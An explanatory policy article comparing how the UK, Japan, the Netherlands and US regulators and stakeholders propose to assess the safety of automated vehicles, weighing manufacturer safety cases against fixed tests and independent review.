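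The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme and requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second. If people switched from trains to driverless cars, each car might be safer than a human driver, but the added traffic might still cause more road deaths.

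Since April 2023, Japan has allowed level 4 services if the operator obtains permission from the local public safety commission. It helped lead the work on the UN rules and will probably apply Regulation 185. In October, Japan raised a difficulty with driving software in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such software can respond flexibly and doesn't need such detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the problems and then decide whether these systems need separate requirements.

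The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, testing and updates. This would avoid separate tests for each kind of AI and a new approval for every model update, but it would rely on those procedures to catch harmful updates, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Safety cases or fixed tests?

NHTSA's consultation on the draft GTR drew responses from carmakers, consumer advocates and state officials. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, supported the GTR's adoption at the UN but objected to important parts of it as a basis for US law. Its main complaint was that manufacturers could not tell when they had complied. The draft did not define the performance of a competent and careful driver or specify how to compare an ADS with one. It also did not specify how many scenarios were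 sufficient, which the Alliance said left "an infinite test space".

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, also called for objective criteria, but mainly so that NHTSA could enforce them. It wants binding safety standards as well as safety cases. In its survey of US adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

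A fixed test is the same for every manufacturer, outsiders can repeat it, and a failure is hard to explain away. Fixed tests suit situations in which the correct behaviour is simple and mistakes are serious. Testing every software release to check that the vehicle stays behind a school bus until the red lights stop flashing might have caught Waymo's fault before children were exposed to it on the road.

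Standard tests are less effective when a situation takes many forms. For example, Waymo's June software might have passed a standard test with one arrangement of cones, even though it did not keep vehicles out of closed freeway lanes. Developers can also tune a system to any test whose details they know. A longer list of tests would help, but those for a motorway truck would be largely irrelevant to a city taxi. A safety case requires the manufacturer to identify the dangers of its own ODD and defend its choice of tests.

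Nobody has the numbers for a complete set of fixed tests, either. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's statement that the "data, methods, and metrics" for ADS performance standards do not yet exist. A regulator that insisted on such standards now would have to choose many of the limits with little evidence. For parking, the EU avoids some of this difficulty by combining a safety case with fixed scenarios for a small, low-speed ODD.

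The Alliance wants clear limits but opposes detailed rules about simulation. It objected that the draft GTR called even for the qualifications of individuals who work on the toolchain, and argued that regulators should examine whether the outputs are reliable. Checking outputs would be a better test where there are plenty of real results for comparison. For rare crashes there are few such results, so an assessor has to rely partly on how the developer built and checked the simulator.

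The sharpest disagreement is over who should review the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, goes further and asks for approval before deployment, third-party review and public summaries with confidential business information removed.

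The Alliance opposes approval before deployment. It argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to require it, that no country yet has the technical capacity for such detailed reviews, and that delays would keep safer vehicles off the road. If independent review is required, it wants employees from a separate part of the company to be eligible as reviewers. It also fears that lawyers could use a frank internal safety analysis against the manufacturer in court, and asks for legal protection against this. This concern matters because a safety case is useful only if engineers write down the weaknesses they know about. But the analysis could be protected from use in court and still be shared with the regulator, who would have to see those weaknesses to judge the safety case.
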